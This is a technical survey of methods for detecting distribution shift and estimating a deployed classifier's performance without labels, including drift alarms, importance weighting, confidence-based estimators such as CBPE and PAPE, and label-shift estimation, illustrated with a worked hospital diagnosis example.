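The first experiments used six public datasets. Halfway through each, the researchers shuffled a quarter of the features for one class. When they shuffled the most informative features, accuracy fell by 9 to 40 points, and MD3 detected all six drops with one false alarm. When they shuffled the least informative features, accuracy barely changed and MD3 raised no alarms. A detector based on Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, also detected all six drops, but it raised six false alarms in those tests and 12 more in the tests where accuracy barely changed.

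On four cybersecurity datasets (two of spam, one of phishing pages and one of network intrusions), MD3 kept accuracy, on average, within about a percentage point of a monitor that had every label. MD3 raised two false alarms and used labels for 5% to 19% of the cases, while the Hellinger detector raised seven and used labels for 16% to 22%. Using the model seems to filter out many irrelevant changes.

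But margin density doesn't measure lost performance either. In the paper's two-dimensional examples with a support vector machine, one shift raised the error by 19 points and the margin density by 0.43. Another raised the error by 5 points but the density by almost as much, 0.42. A third shift moved all the features at once, and the cases landed far from the boundary. It raised the error by 50 points but changed the density by 0.05. The paper calls this last kind of shift rare in practice and leaves it to other detectors.

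MD3 therefore works only if harmful changes move cases into or out of the margin, which usually happens when some informative features change and others do not. The hospital's model gives probabilities for ill and healthy that differ by 0.64 when the sign is present and by 0.78 when it is absent. No cases fall in the margin, so the margin density would be zero in all four months of the table.

### A student that imitates the model

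In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) train a second model, the student, to predict the output of the deployed model, the teacher. They train the teacher on an initial labelled batch of 500 or 1,000 cases, then train the student on the same batch with the teacher's predictions in place of the true labels. After deployment, both models process every new input, and a standard test for a rising error rate tracks how often the student fails to match the teacher. An alarm triggers a request for recent labels, and both models are retrained on those.

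The student has learned to copy the teacher only on familiar inputs, so the two should disagree more on unfamiliar ones. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they can use only the distribution of the inputs, P(X). They hypothesize that a change in the relation between inputs and labels will also reduce the agreement between the two models. In the hospital case there is only one yes-or-no input to learn, so the student would copy the teacher perfectly and the two would never disagree.

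The STUDD paper compared ten approaches on 19 data streams by Cohen's kappa, which measures how far predictions beat chance, and by the share of cases that needed labels. On a stream of insect recordings with an abrupt change, STUDD reached a kappa of 0.79, the same as a detector that had every label, while a model that was never updated reached 0.56. On a bike-rental stream, STUDD raised no alarm and scored 0.02, while the detectors with labels scored about 0.3. Across all the streams, STUDD's average rank for kappa was 6.97, better only than never updating, but it used the fewest labels of any method that could update the model.

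KS alarms on individual features ranked much better for kappa, at 4.50, but that may be weak evidence about detection. On the bike stream they scored 0.33 and used labels for 98% of the cases, the same as a baseline that retrained on a fixed schedule. An alarm that goes off in every window amounts to a retraining schedule, and in this kind of comparison it gets credit for the retraining.

### Changes in the model's explanations

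Mougan and colleagues monitor the distribution of feature attributions, which they calculate as Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and is zero if the model ignores the feature.

An engineer first calculates these attributions for a held-out set of old cases and for the new cases. The engineer then trains a simple classifier on half of the combined set to tell old attributions from new, and measures its AUC on the other half. If the AUC is close to 0.5, the model is using its features as it did before. If it is clearly higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features account for the difference.

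This avoids the false alarm from the unused third feature. It can also detect a change in how features combine, as in the earlier correlation experiment, and changes that cancel out in the predictions. In one example, a model adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and the new data swap the two ranges. The swap changes the distribution of the attributions but not that of the predictions. An explanation alarm can, however, occur without a loss of accuracy. If the target is still the sum of the two features, a linear model that has learned the rule is as accurate after the swap as before.

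Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 survey data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They then compared its attributions on that data with its attributions on 2018 data from California and other places. California was the closest match and Puerto Rico the most distant, with citizenship status as the feature that changed most. This ranks places by how differently the model uses its features, which could help an engineer decide where to look first, but it doesn't rank them by error. The researchers state that the method cannot detect concept shift or predict how far performance will fall. At the hospital, where the model has only one feature, the attributions would add no information beyond the scans, and the AUC would again be 0.605.

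### Recent claims to detect concept drift without labels

Two recent papers use "concept drift" in their titles or abstracts for alarms that respond to inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, from American Express, claims to detect concept drift accurately. It then states that without labels one can detect a change in P(X) alone or in both P(X) and P(Y|X), and it sets out to test whether P(X) has changed.

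The method splits the training data, a reference set and the new data into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then applies a t-test to the differences between the two distances. Using batches saves computing time, which matters with very large datasets. In simulations with 100 normally distributed features and a fixed computing budget, one version missed 1% of cases in which every feature's mean moved by 0.04 standard deviations. A standard test with the same distance measure missed 84%. Another version missed 5% or fewer of the changes in correlation, while separate KS tests on each feature missed more than 90%.

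These are real gains in sensitivity to changes in P(X). But the simulations contain no labels and no deployed model, so they can't show whether any of the detected changes would hurt a model's performance. In these simulations, even the detector that learns from past drift checks was trained on whether the inputs had changed. To treat its alarms as signs of concept drift in the narrower sense, a company would have to assume that P(Y|X) changes when P(X) does.

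Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, test their two detectors on real measurements. The first, CFPT, has the deployed model label the new inputs and keeps only labels with at least 90% confidence. It trains a set of decision trees on the old labelled data, continues training them on the newly labelled cases, and raises an alarm if the trees' fit differs greatly between the two phases. The second, TabAutoDrift, trains a neural network on the old data twice, once normally and once after the network has learned the structure of the new inputs, and compares the two results.

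One dataset contains Bluetooth signal strengths used to work out a device's position. The deployed model was trained on ten positions, and ten of the 30 later batches included signals from new ones. TabAutoDrift detected nine of these ten batches and CFPT detected eight, both without false alarms. The best of the established detectors detected seven and raised three false alarms. The other dataset contains faults in wireless links, and five of eight batches included new types of fault. CFPT classified all eight batches correctly, and TabAutoDrift misclassified two.

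Both detectors respond to new classes. A model that knows ten positions is bound to be wrong about an eleventh, and signals from a new position usually look different, so P(X) and P(Y|X) change together by design. The results are impressive in that setting. But Tziouvaras and colleagues also describe their detectors as working for any type of drift that degrades the model, and their list of types includes a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, which no label-free detector can find. The tests also don't include a harmless change, because the batches without drift contain only the original classes. The lack of false alarms on the Bluetooth data shows that the detectors tolerate ordinary variation, but not that they can distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

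### The case for input alarms

Input alarms are still useful because they take little effort and give early warning. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that accepts 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next year. The bank has to wait 12 months to find out whether about five of them default, but it can immediately compare their attributes with those of earlier customers. A large change is a good reason to find out who is now applying and why.

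An alarm also warns the team that its last measurement may be out of date. The hospital measured its 15% error when 55% of patients had the sign. Once that share reaches 76%, the old figure describes a different mix of patients from the current one, whether the true error has risen or fallen.

The sensible response to an alarm is to investigate before retraining. Someone at the hospital can check within a day whether the extra signs come from one scanner or one referring clinic, and then obtain some diagnoses. MD3 includes this step by requesting labels after each alarm, so a false alarm leads to some extra labelling but not to the replacement of a working model.

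Under that arrangement, nobody checks the labels while the alarm is silent, so the narrower disease definition would go unnoticed for as long as the scans looked normal. *Time to Retrain?*, from Concordia University and the telecoms company Ericsson, avoids this weakness by having experts label a small sample at predictable intervals, whether or not the inputs have changed. The sample is normally no more than 1% of the cases in each window.

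## Estimating performance by assuming no concept shift

Most methods for estimating performance without labels assume that labels depend on inputs in the same way after deployment as before. If that is true, a team can work out a model's current error from its old labelled records. The hospital would only have to count how often each kind of scan now arrives, which takes no new diagnoses.

The assumption has two parts. There must be no concept shift, meaning that P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X) for every input that occurs in the target data. There must also be overlap, meaning that P(x) > 0 wherever Q(x) > 0.

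### Reweighting the old records

The target error is the sum, over all inputs x, of Q(x) × Q(Y ≠ f(x) | x). Without concept shift, the model is wrong about each kind of input as often as it used to be, so P can replace Q in the last term. With overlap, one can also multiply and divide by P(x):

target error = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × P(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). The whole expression is an average over the source data in which a mistake on input x counts w(x) times. With n old labelled cases, this gives

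estimated target error = (1/n) × sum of w(x) over the old cases that the model got wrong

At the hospital, the sign now appears in 76% of scans instead of 55%, so old patients with the sign get a weight of 0.76/0.55, or 1.38. Those without it get 0.24/0.45, or 0.53. The 100 false alarms in the old records then count as 138 and the 50 missed cases as 27, for a total of 165 mistakes per 1,000 patients, an estimated error of 16.5%. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces importance weighting to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000. Ben David and colleagues examined the same reweighting as a way to train models.

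When the assumption is false, nothing in the calculation shows it. Two of the months in the previous section had 760 signs and true errors of 8% and 32%, but the estimate for both is 16.5%. Under the narrower definition of the disease, the scans don't change, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 15% while the true error is 35%.

Faulty data can have the same effect. Suppose the patients have not changed, but a software fault erases the sign from a fifth of the scans that should show it, so the monitor receives 440 signs instead of 550. Importance weighting then estimates an error of 14.2%, slightly lower than before. The true error has risen to 22%, because the model misses 90 more ill patients and raises only 20 fewer false alarms. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a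 change originates. The paper addresses cases where the population changes and the data develop faults at the same time.

### Estimating the weights

With a single yes-or-no input, the weights come from counting. A model with dozens of features rarely meets exactly the same input twice, so a team has to estimate them. The usual way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new, just like the one behind the drift alarm in the previous section. If h(x) is the classifier's probability that input x is new, and the team trained it on n₁ old and n₂ new cases, then

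w(x) = (n₁ / n₂) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

Of the hospital's 2,000 old and new patients, 1,310 show the sign, and 760 of those are new. So h is 0.58 for patients with the sign, and the formula gives 1.38 again.

When h is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot. Between h = 0.95 and h = 0.97, the weight rises from 19 to 32. Old cases with h close to 1 are the ones that look most like the new cases, so the estimate depends most on the weights that are hardest to get right.

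### Missing cases and heavy cases

Importance weighting can also fail when the relation between inputs and labels is stable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new patients have a marking on their scans that no old patient had. The hospital has no record of how often the model is wrong about such patients, and calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Their error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall error rate could lie anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide.

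The software may still return a precise figure because it adds up mistakes only over the old cases, none of which has the marking. Averaging the weights over all the old cases can reveal the problem, since the average should be 1 and here it would be 0.9. But many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which makes this check useless.

Overlap can also exist but be too small to give a reliable estimate. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 old patients were children, but 300 of the 1,000 new ones are. Each old child then gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each old adult about 0.71. Each child the model got wrong adds 3 percentage points to the estimated error. If the model's error rate on children is about 15%, it could easily have been wrong about none of those ten or about three of them, and the estimate would differ by 9 percentage points.

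Effective sample size is a standard measure of this problem. It is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the hospital's original weights, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,178, or 849, so reweighting loses little precision. With the children, it is 1,000² / 9,495, or 105, so the hospital learns about as much from its 1,000 diagnoses as it would from 105 without reweighting.

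The effective sample size falls quickly as more features shift. If k independent, normally distributed features each move by d standard deviations, it is about n × e^(−kd²). With 20 features that each move by half a standard deviation, 1,000 labelled cases give an effective sample size of about seven. The weights also have no upper limit in this example, even though every input possible in the new data was possible in the old. A team that calculates the effective sample size from its own sample may overestimate it, because the sample may not include the cases with the largest weights.

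*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) studies a compromise for training that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 counts every case equally, and a power of 1 applies the full correction. The method averages over models trained with different powers. In the example of the children, a power of one half would make the estimate more stable by raising the effective sample size from 105 to 787. But children would then make up 6% of the weighted records instead of 30%, so the estimate would describe the wrong mix of patients.

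### Averaging the model's confidence

The other main approach relies on the model's own confidence scores. A model is calibrated if predictions made with confidence c are correct in a fraction c of cases. The hospital can calibrate its model from the old records: "disease" was right for 450 of 550 patients, so that prediction gets a confidence of 82%, and "no disease" was right for 400 of 450, so it gets 89%. In the new month, the average confidence is

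0.76 × 0.818 + 0.24 × 0.889 = 0.835

An accuracy of 83.5% means an error of 16.5%, the same as before. The two methods agree here because each confidence level belongs to exactly one kind of scan.

Researchers had long used average confidence as a simple baseline. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) showed when it is a justified estimate of accuracy. Accuracy is the average, over all confidence levels, of the share of predictions that are correct at each level. If that share equals the confidence at every level, accuracy equals the average confidence. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. It is also consistent, because its variance is at most 1/(4n), which shrinks towards zero as the number of predictions n grows.

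The proof requires the model to be calibrated on the target data. A team can check calibration only on the source data, because it has no labels for the target data.

Kivimäki and colleagues also derive confidence intervals. If the model is calibrated and the cases are independent, each prediction is correct with a probability equal to its confidence. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, like the number of heads from tossing coins with different biases. Software can compute this distribution exactly from the scores. For the hospital's 1,000 new patients, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 81% to 86%, so the error should be between 14% and 19%. The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the months with errors of 8% and 32% both fall well outside it.

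To test the intervals, Kivimäki and colleagues generated confidence scores and then drew each label at random with the score as its probability. They simulated a shift that reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. In batches of 100 to 500 predictions, the 95% intervals contained the actual accuracy about 95% of the time. The intervals then used in the software of NannyML, a monitoring company that employs two of the paper's four authors, were much too wide. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but drawing the labels this way guarantees that the scores stay calibrated after the shift.

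### One confidence level, two kinds of patient

Covariate shift can make a model poorly calibrated even when the disease has not changed. Suppose the hospital also records each patient's age, which its model ignores. Among patients with the sign, 90% of those over 50 are ill, compared with 60% of the younger ones. These rates stay the same in the new month, but far more of the patients with the sign are young.

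| Patients | Old records | of whom ill | New month | of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present, over 50 | 400 | 360 | 360 | 324 |
| Sign present, 50 or under | 150 | 90 | 400 | 240 |
| Sign absent | 450 | 50 | 240 | 27 |

The model gives every patient with the sign a confidence of 82%. That was right for the old mix, in which 450 of the 550 patients with the sign were ill. In the new month, only 564 of 760 are ill, or 74%. The average confidence still implies an error of 16.5%, but the true error is 22.3%.

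The chance of disease at a given confidence level is an average over the kinds of input that receive that confidence, weighted by how common each kind is. If the mix changes, this average can change even when the chance of disease for each kind of input stays the same. A model that used age could have the same problem with some other feature, because any model that reduces many features to one score will give some unlike cases the same score. The mix makes no difference if the model's score matches the true chance of being correct for each kind of input.

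The example also shows that whether there is concept shift depends on which variables the hospital records. The relation between the sign and the diagnosis has changed, but not once age is taken into account. Importance weighting on the sign alone gives an estimate of 16.5%. When age is included, the younger patients with the sign get a weight of 2.67, which gives the correct estimate of 22.3%.

Each feature included in the weights reduces the effective sample size. Adding age cuts it from 849 to 658, and an irrelevant feature that had shifted as much would cut it equally without correcting anything. If the date of the scan were included, overlap would fail completely because no new scan has an old date. Some methods instead compare only a few groups that matter for the model's errors, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* calls slices, but somebody has to know which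 groups matter.

### Average confidence under simulated shift

Kivimäki and colleagues ran a harder test in which the models had to be calibrated from data. They trained seven common classifiers on 100,000 simulated cases with two features, 80% of them easy to predict and 20% hard. They calibrated the models on another 25,000 cases, then raised the share of hard cases step by step to 60%. The rule that generated the labels never changed, so the shift was purely covariate shift. Each estimate used a batch of 500 predictions, and each reported figure is an average over 1,000 batches.

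When a straight line was the best boundary between the two classes, accuracy estimates based on average confidence with calibrated scores were off by a mean of 1.3 points. A variant that subtracts the drop in average confidence from the old accuracy was off by 1.6 points. ATC, which counts predictions above a confidence threshold, was off by 4.9 points with calibrated scores and 6.6 without.

When the labels depended on the distance from a circle, average confidence stayed within 1.5 points of the true accuracy for five of the seven models, but it failed for naive Bayes and logistic regression. The logistic regression had almost no calibration error on the original data (0.1%). On the shifted data, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, little better than chance, but the estimate hardly moved and missed by an average of 26.8 points. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary, so it gives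 similar scores to points in very different positions relative to the circle, much as the hospital's model does with older and younger patients.

Across all models and shifts, the correlation between the estimate's error and the calibration error on the shifted data was 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circular one. Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that average confidence reduces the problem of estimating accuracy to one of calibration. This is useful because calibration is well studied, but a team with a complicated real dataset has no direct way to find out whether its model stays calibrated. Gradient-boosted trees, the best of the seven models on this data, stayed calibrated in both experiments, but Kivimäki and colleagues suspect this is because the data is simple.

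### From accuracy to other measures

Accuracy is often the wrong measure. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99% accurate. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), available in NannyML's software, extends average confidence to other measures by estimating the number of each type of correct and incorrect prediction.

At the hospital, the model predicts disease for 760 patients with 82% confidence, which implies 622 correct alarms and 138 false ones. Its 240 predictions of no disease imply 213 correct results and 27 missed cases. The hospital can use these four counts to estimate any measure that depends on them. Estimated recall, the share of ill patients whom the model finds, is 622/649, or 96%, up from 90% in the old records. The hospital would therefore expect a higher overall error rate but a smaller share of missed cases. CBPE's estimate of accuracy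 is the same as average confidence, and it has the same weakness when calibration fails.

### Recalibrating for the new mix

Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE) combines CBPE with importance weights. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference. Three of the four authors work at NannyML, which offers PAPE in its own software. The method has five steps:

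1. Collect labelled source cases and a batch of unlabelled target cases.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart.
3. Turn its output into an importance weight for every source case.
4. Fit a new calibration curve to the deployed model's scores and the old labels, with each case counted according to its weight.
5. Apply the curve to the model's scores on the target cases, and use CBPE to estimate performance.

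With the hospital's records of sign and age, the weights in step 4 give the old patients with the sign the same mix of ages as the new ones. After weighting, 564 of these 760 patients are ill, so the corrected confidence is 74% instead of 82%. Step 5 then gives the correct error, 22.3%. The corrected scores are used only to estimate performance, so the deployed model's predictions don't change.

Białek and colleagues prove that if the corrected scores differ from the true frequencies on the target data by α on average, the estimate of accuracy is off by at most α. The same bound holds for any measure that is an average over individual cases, but not for F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall.

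Another approach, multicalibration, calibrates the model for many possible mixes in advance. If the hospital had given older and younger patients separate confidences of 90% and 60%, average confidence would have been right for any mix of the two. Białek and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift if the true importance weights are among the patterns that the calibration allowed for. If they aren't, the calibration error can grow by as much as the average gap between the true weights and the closest allowed pattern. With many features, there are very many patterns to prepare for. PAPE has to deal only with the shift that occurred, but it needs a new calibration curve for every batch.

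PAPE's advantage over plain importance weighting is less obvious, since both use the same weights. Białek and colleagues argue that importance weighting is noisy in small samples because it averages zeros and ones, while PAPE averages smooth scores. They prove that PAPE has the lower variance when there is no shift. However, the proof assumes the calibrated scores are exactly right, whereas in practice the team has to estimate them from the same limited set of labels. At the hospital, both methods return the same figure from the same records, so neither can be more precise. Any advantage must come from smoothing across similar scores, which probably helps when a model produces thousands of different scores.

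### Tests on census data

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data from the 50 states, using five prediction tasks such as whether a person has a job or earns a high income. For each state and task, they trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on labelled data from 2016, and estimated performance on data from 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After they dropped small datasets and models that did worse than chance, 959 combinations of state, task and model remained, with 36,557 batches.

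They measured each miss in standard errors. One standard error is how much a model's performance typically varies between random batches of 2,000, which is about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. The table gives the average miss for three measures of performance. AUROC is the AUC described earlier, applied here to positive and negative cases.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
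|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE came first on all three measures, but for accuracy its lead over importance weighting and CBPE is small. All three methods do much better than assuming that nothing has changed. They are also close to the best possible result, since even someone who knew the true accuracy would miss by about 0.8 on average because of chance variation between batches. CBPE made more large errors than its average suggests, scoring 1.75 for accuracy when large errors are penalised more heavily, against 1.40 for importance weighting and 1.28 for PAPE.

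PAPE's advantage was largest when performance had changed a lot. When the change was within two standard errors, the earlier performance figure was accurate enough. In a separate test on employment in California, with batches of 100 to 5,000 people, every method did worse on small batches, especially importance weighting. Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best with few features, because more features make the weights harder to estimate.

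The census is a fairly easy test because the estimators used labels from the same state one or two years earlier, and relationships such as the one between education and income change slowly. The results are good evidence that these methods handle ordinary changes in a population. They can't show how well the methods work after a sudden change in P(Y|X), because the researchers did not separate covariate shift from concept shift in the data.

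### PAPE when the assumption fails

PAPE's main limitation is concept shift. Its developers, Białek and colleagues, write that the method will not work when such shift occurs, though the conference slides say only that it is "not guaranteed to work". NannyML's product documentation, *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation*, calls the assumption of no concept drift a strong limitation and warns of inaccurate results when that assumption fails. It adds that PAPE will probably fail if inputs move into regions new to the model.

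The paper has no experiment that injects concept shift and measures the damage. Its nearest test uses eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data on subjects such as diabetes and hospital readmission. Białek and colleagues say these shifts may not fit their assumption of no concept shift. Kivimäki and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with this one, had earlier avoided the benchmark because, in their view, all of its datasets contain concept shift.

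PAPE again did best on TableShift, with an average miss of 1.52 standard errors for accuracy, against 1.59 for importance weighting, 1.79 for CBPE and 2.11 for assuming no change. All four misses are larger than on the census data for accuracy but smaller for AUROC and F1. Even the miss from assuming no change is smaller for those two measures, which suggests that they had changed less. Because some of the shifted datasets were small, the researchers merged the shifted and unshifted cases, and the labelled data used to fit the estimators included cases from the shifted populations. A real monitor would have no such labels, so the test was easier than deployment in this respect. The result shows that PAPE can handle a mixture of populations partly represented in its fitting data, which is a much weaker claim than robustness to concept shift.

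A change in the hospital's guideline would make all of these methods fail, because the scans, the weights and the calibration curve would stay the same. Kivimäki and colleagues advise using confidence-based estimates only where a team has reason to expect no concept shift, and together with a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. How often that expectation is justified is an empirical question. Later sections also consider assumptions that allow the relation between inputs and labels to change by a limited amount.

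### When only some of the old cases have labels

So far, every case in the source data has had a label. In lending and medicine, some labels are often missing, because a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a hospital has test results only for the patients its doctors chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends importance weighting to this situation, known as selective labels, to predict how a model will perform at a new site before anyone uses it there.

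Suppose the hospital confirmed the diagnosis of all 550 old patients with the sign but of only 90 of the 450 without it, and 10 of those 90 were ill. The model made 110 mistakes on these 640 confirmed cases, an error of 17.2%, although its true error on all 1,000 patients was 15%. Each confirmed patient without the sign represents five such patients, so the hospital also multiplies their importance weight by five. The 10 missed cases then count as 10 × 0.53 × 5, or about 27, and the estimate for the new month is again 16.5%.

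In general, let D be 1 if a source case has a label and 0 if not, and let π(X) be the share of source cases with input X that have one. Then

target error = average over the source cases of w(X) × D/π(X) × (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if right)

The formula requires four assumptions:

- Among source cases with the same recorded input, whether a case has a label is unrelated to what the label is.
- P(Y|X) is the same in the source and target data.
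- Every kind of source case has some chance of getting a label.
- The importance weights have an upper limit, which is a stronger form of overlap.

Ulichney and Coston say that the first two cannot be tested directly from the data, while the third can be partly tested. The condition on who gets a label is hard to meet in a hospital, because doctors act on things that nobody writes down. If, among patients without the sign, they had tested those who looked unwell, their 90 tests might have found 30 of the 50 ill patients instead of 10. The estimate for the new month would then be 21.8% instead of 16.5%, even if both populations and the disease were stable.

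Multiplying two estimated weights can make the result very unstable, so Ulichney and Coston use double machine learning. They first train a model on the labelled source cases to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the inputs, and average its predictions over the target inputs. To correct this average, they add a weighted average of the differences between actual and predicted error on the labelled source cases. They fit these auxiliary models on separate data from the cases used in the final calculation. The remaining bias depends on products of the auxiliary models' errors, so two errors of 10% contribute closer to 1%.

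They tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They used one hospital with typical patients as the source and three hospitals with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups as targets. In the main experiment, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label. Their estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error at all three, and the overestimate grew as labels depended more on age. On total error, which includes random variation as well as bias, simpler methods did about as well at two of the hospitals, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

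The researchers also used real outcomes from four laboratory measures, including markers of heart damage. These outcomes were available only if a doctor had ordered the test. For one heart marker, the uncorrected source figure was well below the researchers' estimate at two of the target hospitals. The results for untested patients are unknown, so this comparison can show that the choice of method matters but not which method is right.

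Unlike the PAPE paper, Ulichney and Coston's paper tests estimators under deliberate concept shift. In simulated data, they changed P(Y|X) in the target population by increasing amounts, and every estimator became steadily more biased, though double machine learning and simple reweighting did best. The same happened when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and who got a label. The double machine learning estimator performed much better with scarce labels and extreme weights, problems that more data or better statistics can reduce.

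## Label shift and other assumptions about what stays fixed

Covariate shift assumes that the chance of disease stays fixed for each kind of scan. Label shift assumes that the sign's frequency stays fixed among the ill and among the healthy, at 90% and 20% in the earlier outbreak example. For the month with 760 signs in 1,000 scans, the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the model.

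### Recovering the new label frequencies

Let π be the share of new patients who are ill. The sign then appears in 90% of that group and in 20% of everyone else, so

0.9 × π + 0.2 × (1 − π) = 0.76

The solution is π = 0.56/0.7, or 80%. The model misses 10% of the 800 ill patients and raises false alarms for 20% of the 200 healthy ones. That makes 80 + 40 = 120 mistakes, an error rate of 12%, down from 15%.

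Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of labels. Their method, black box shift estimation (BBSE), uses the model's confusion matrix C, in which the entry C(i, j) is the share of source cases with prediction i and true label j. Let w(j) be the new frequency of label j divided by its old frequency, and let q(i) be the share of target cases for which the model predicts i. Under label shift, C × w = q, and inverting the matrix gives the weights:

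w = C⁻¹ × q

For the hospital, this means solving two equations:

0.45 × w(ill) + 0.10 × w(healthy) = 0.76
0.05 × w(ill) + 0.40 × w(healthy) = 0.24

The weights are 1.6 for ill patients and 0.4 for healthy ones. The 50 missed cases in the old records therefore count as 80 and the 100 false alarms as 40. The total of 120 again gives an error rate of 12.0%.

BBSE requires that label shift holds, that every label in the target data also occurs in the source data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The last requirement fails if the model predicts disease equally often for ill and healthy patients, since its predictions then contain no information about how many are ill. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a version of the estimator in 1966.

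The main alternative is expectation-maximisation (EM), which uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. It starts from the old label frequencies, averages the predicted probabilities over the new cases to get new frequencies, corrects each probability to match, and repeats. At the hospital, the first average is 65% ill, the second is 72%, and later averages settle at 80%. The first average is also the estimate under covariate shift, because the method has not yet changed the relation between sign and disease.

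*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that EM with a calibration step clearly beat confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons. But EM depends on good calibration, so BBSE may be safer for a model whose probabilities are unreliable.

### How precise the estimate is

The hospital divides by 0.7, the gap between the two rates at which the sign appears, and this enlarges any sampling error. Allowing for chance in both the old records and the new scans, the estimated share of ill patients is 80%, give or take about 5 points, and the estimated error is 12%, give or take about 2 points. If the sign appeared in 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the hospital would divide by 0.1, and a typical sampling error of 1.6 points in the new scans would become 16 points in the estimated share of ill patients. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove for BBSE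 also grows without limit as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

These margins rely on large-sample approximations, which can be unreliable when samples are small. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) built prediction sets meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target cases, sets based on estimated weights often contained it less often than that. Their method puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest weights compatible with all these intervals. They prove that the resulting weight intervals are valid at any sample size and never wider than those from an earlier method that carries the intervals through the matrix inversion.

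The guarantee makes the intervals wide. For the hospital, the weight for ill patients could be from about 1.3 to 1.9, which means that between about 65% and 96% of patients could be ill. The intervals are wider than they need to be because the method treats each entry separately and ignores, for example, that the shares with and without the sign must add up to 1. Li and colleagues note that adding such constraints would shrink the region but make it harder to compute.

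### Opposite verdicts from the same scans

Both estimates for the new month use the same old records and the same 1,000 scans.

| | Old records | New month under covariate shift | New month under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, sign present | 450 | 622 | 720 |
| Healthy, sign present (false alarm) | 100 | 138 | 40 |
| Ill, sign absent (missed case) | 50 | 27 | 80 |
| Healthy, sign absent | 400 | 213 | 160 |
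| Error | 15% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

If the hospital had set its limit at 15%, it would need to act under covariate shift but not under label shift. The types of mistake differ even more than the totals. Under covariate shift the model misses about half as many ill patients as before, while under label shift it misses 60% more, even though its overall error has fallen. A hospital that cares most about missed cases might therefore worry more about label shift.

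This situation underlies Corollary 1 of Garg and colleagues, the earlier result that no single method works for every kind of shift. Any method returns the same estimate for the same data, so it cannot be correct both when the true figure is 16.5% and when it is 12.0%.

Their Example 1 has a single numeric input. In the source data, inputs with label 0 follow one bell curve and inputs with label 1 follow another, and a share α of the cases have label 0. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves, with a share β from the first. Under label shift, β is simply the new frequency of label 0. Under covariate shift, the mixture has changed for some other reason, and each input still has its old chance of either label. The two resulting errors differ by

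covariate-shift error − label-shift error = (α − β) × (D₁ − D₀)

D₁ measures how much the two labels' inputs overlap in the region where the model predicts 1, and D₀ does the same where it predicts 0. Each is the sum (or integral) over its region of P(x | label 0) × P(x | label 1) / P(x). For the hospital, with healthy patients as label 0, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2. D₁ is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.55, or 0.327, and D₀ is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.45, or 0.178. The difference is 0.3 × 0.149, or 4.5 percentage points.

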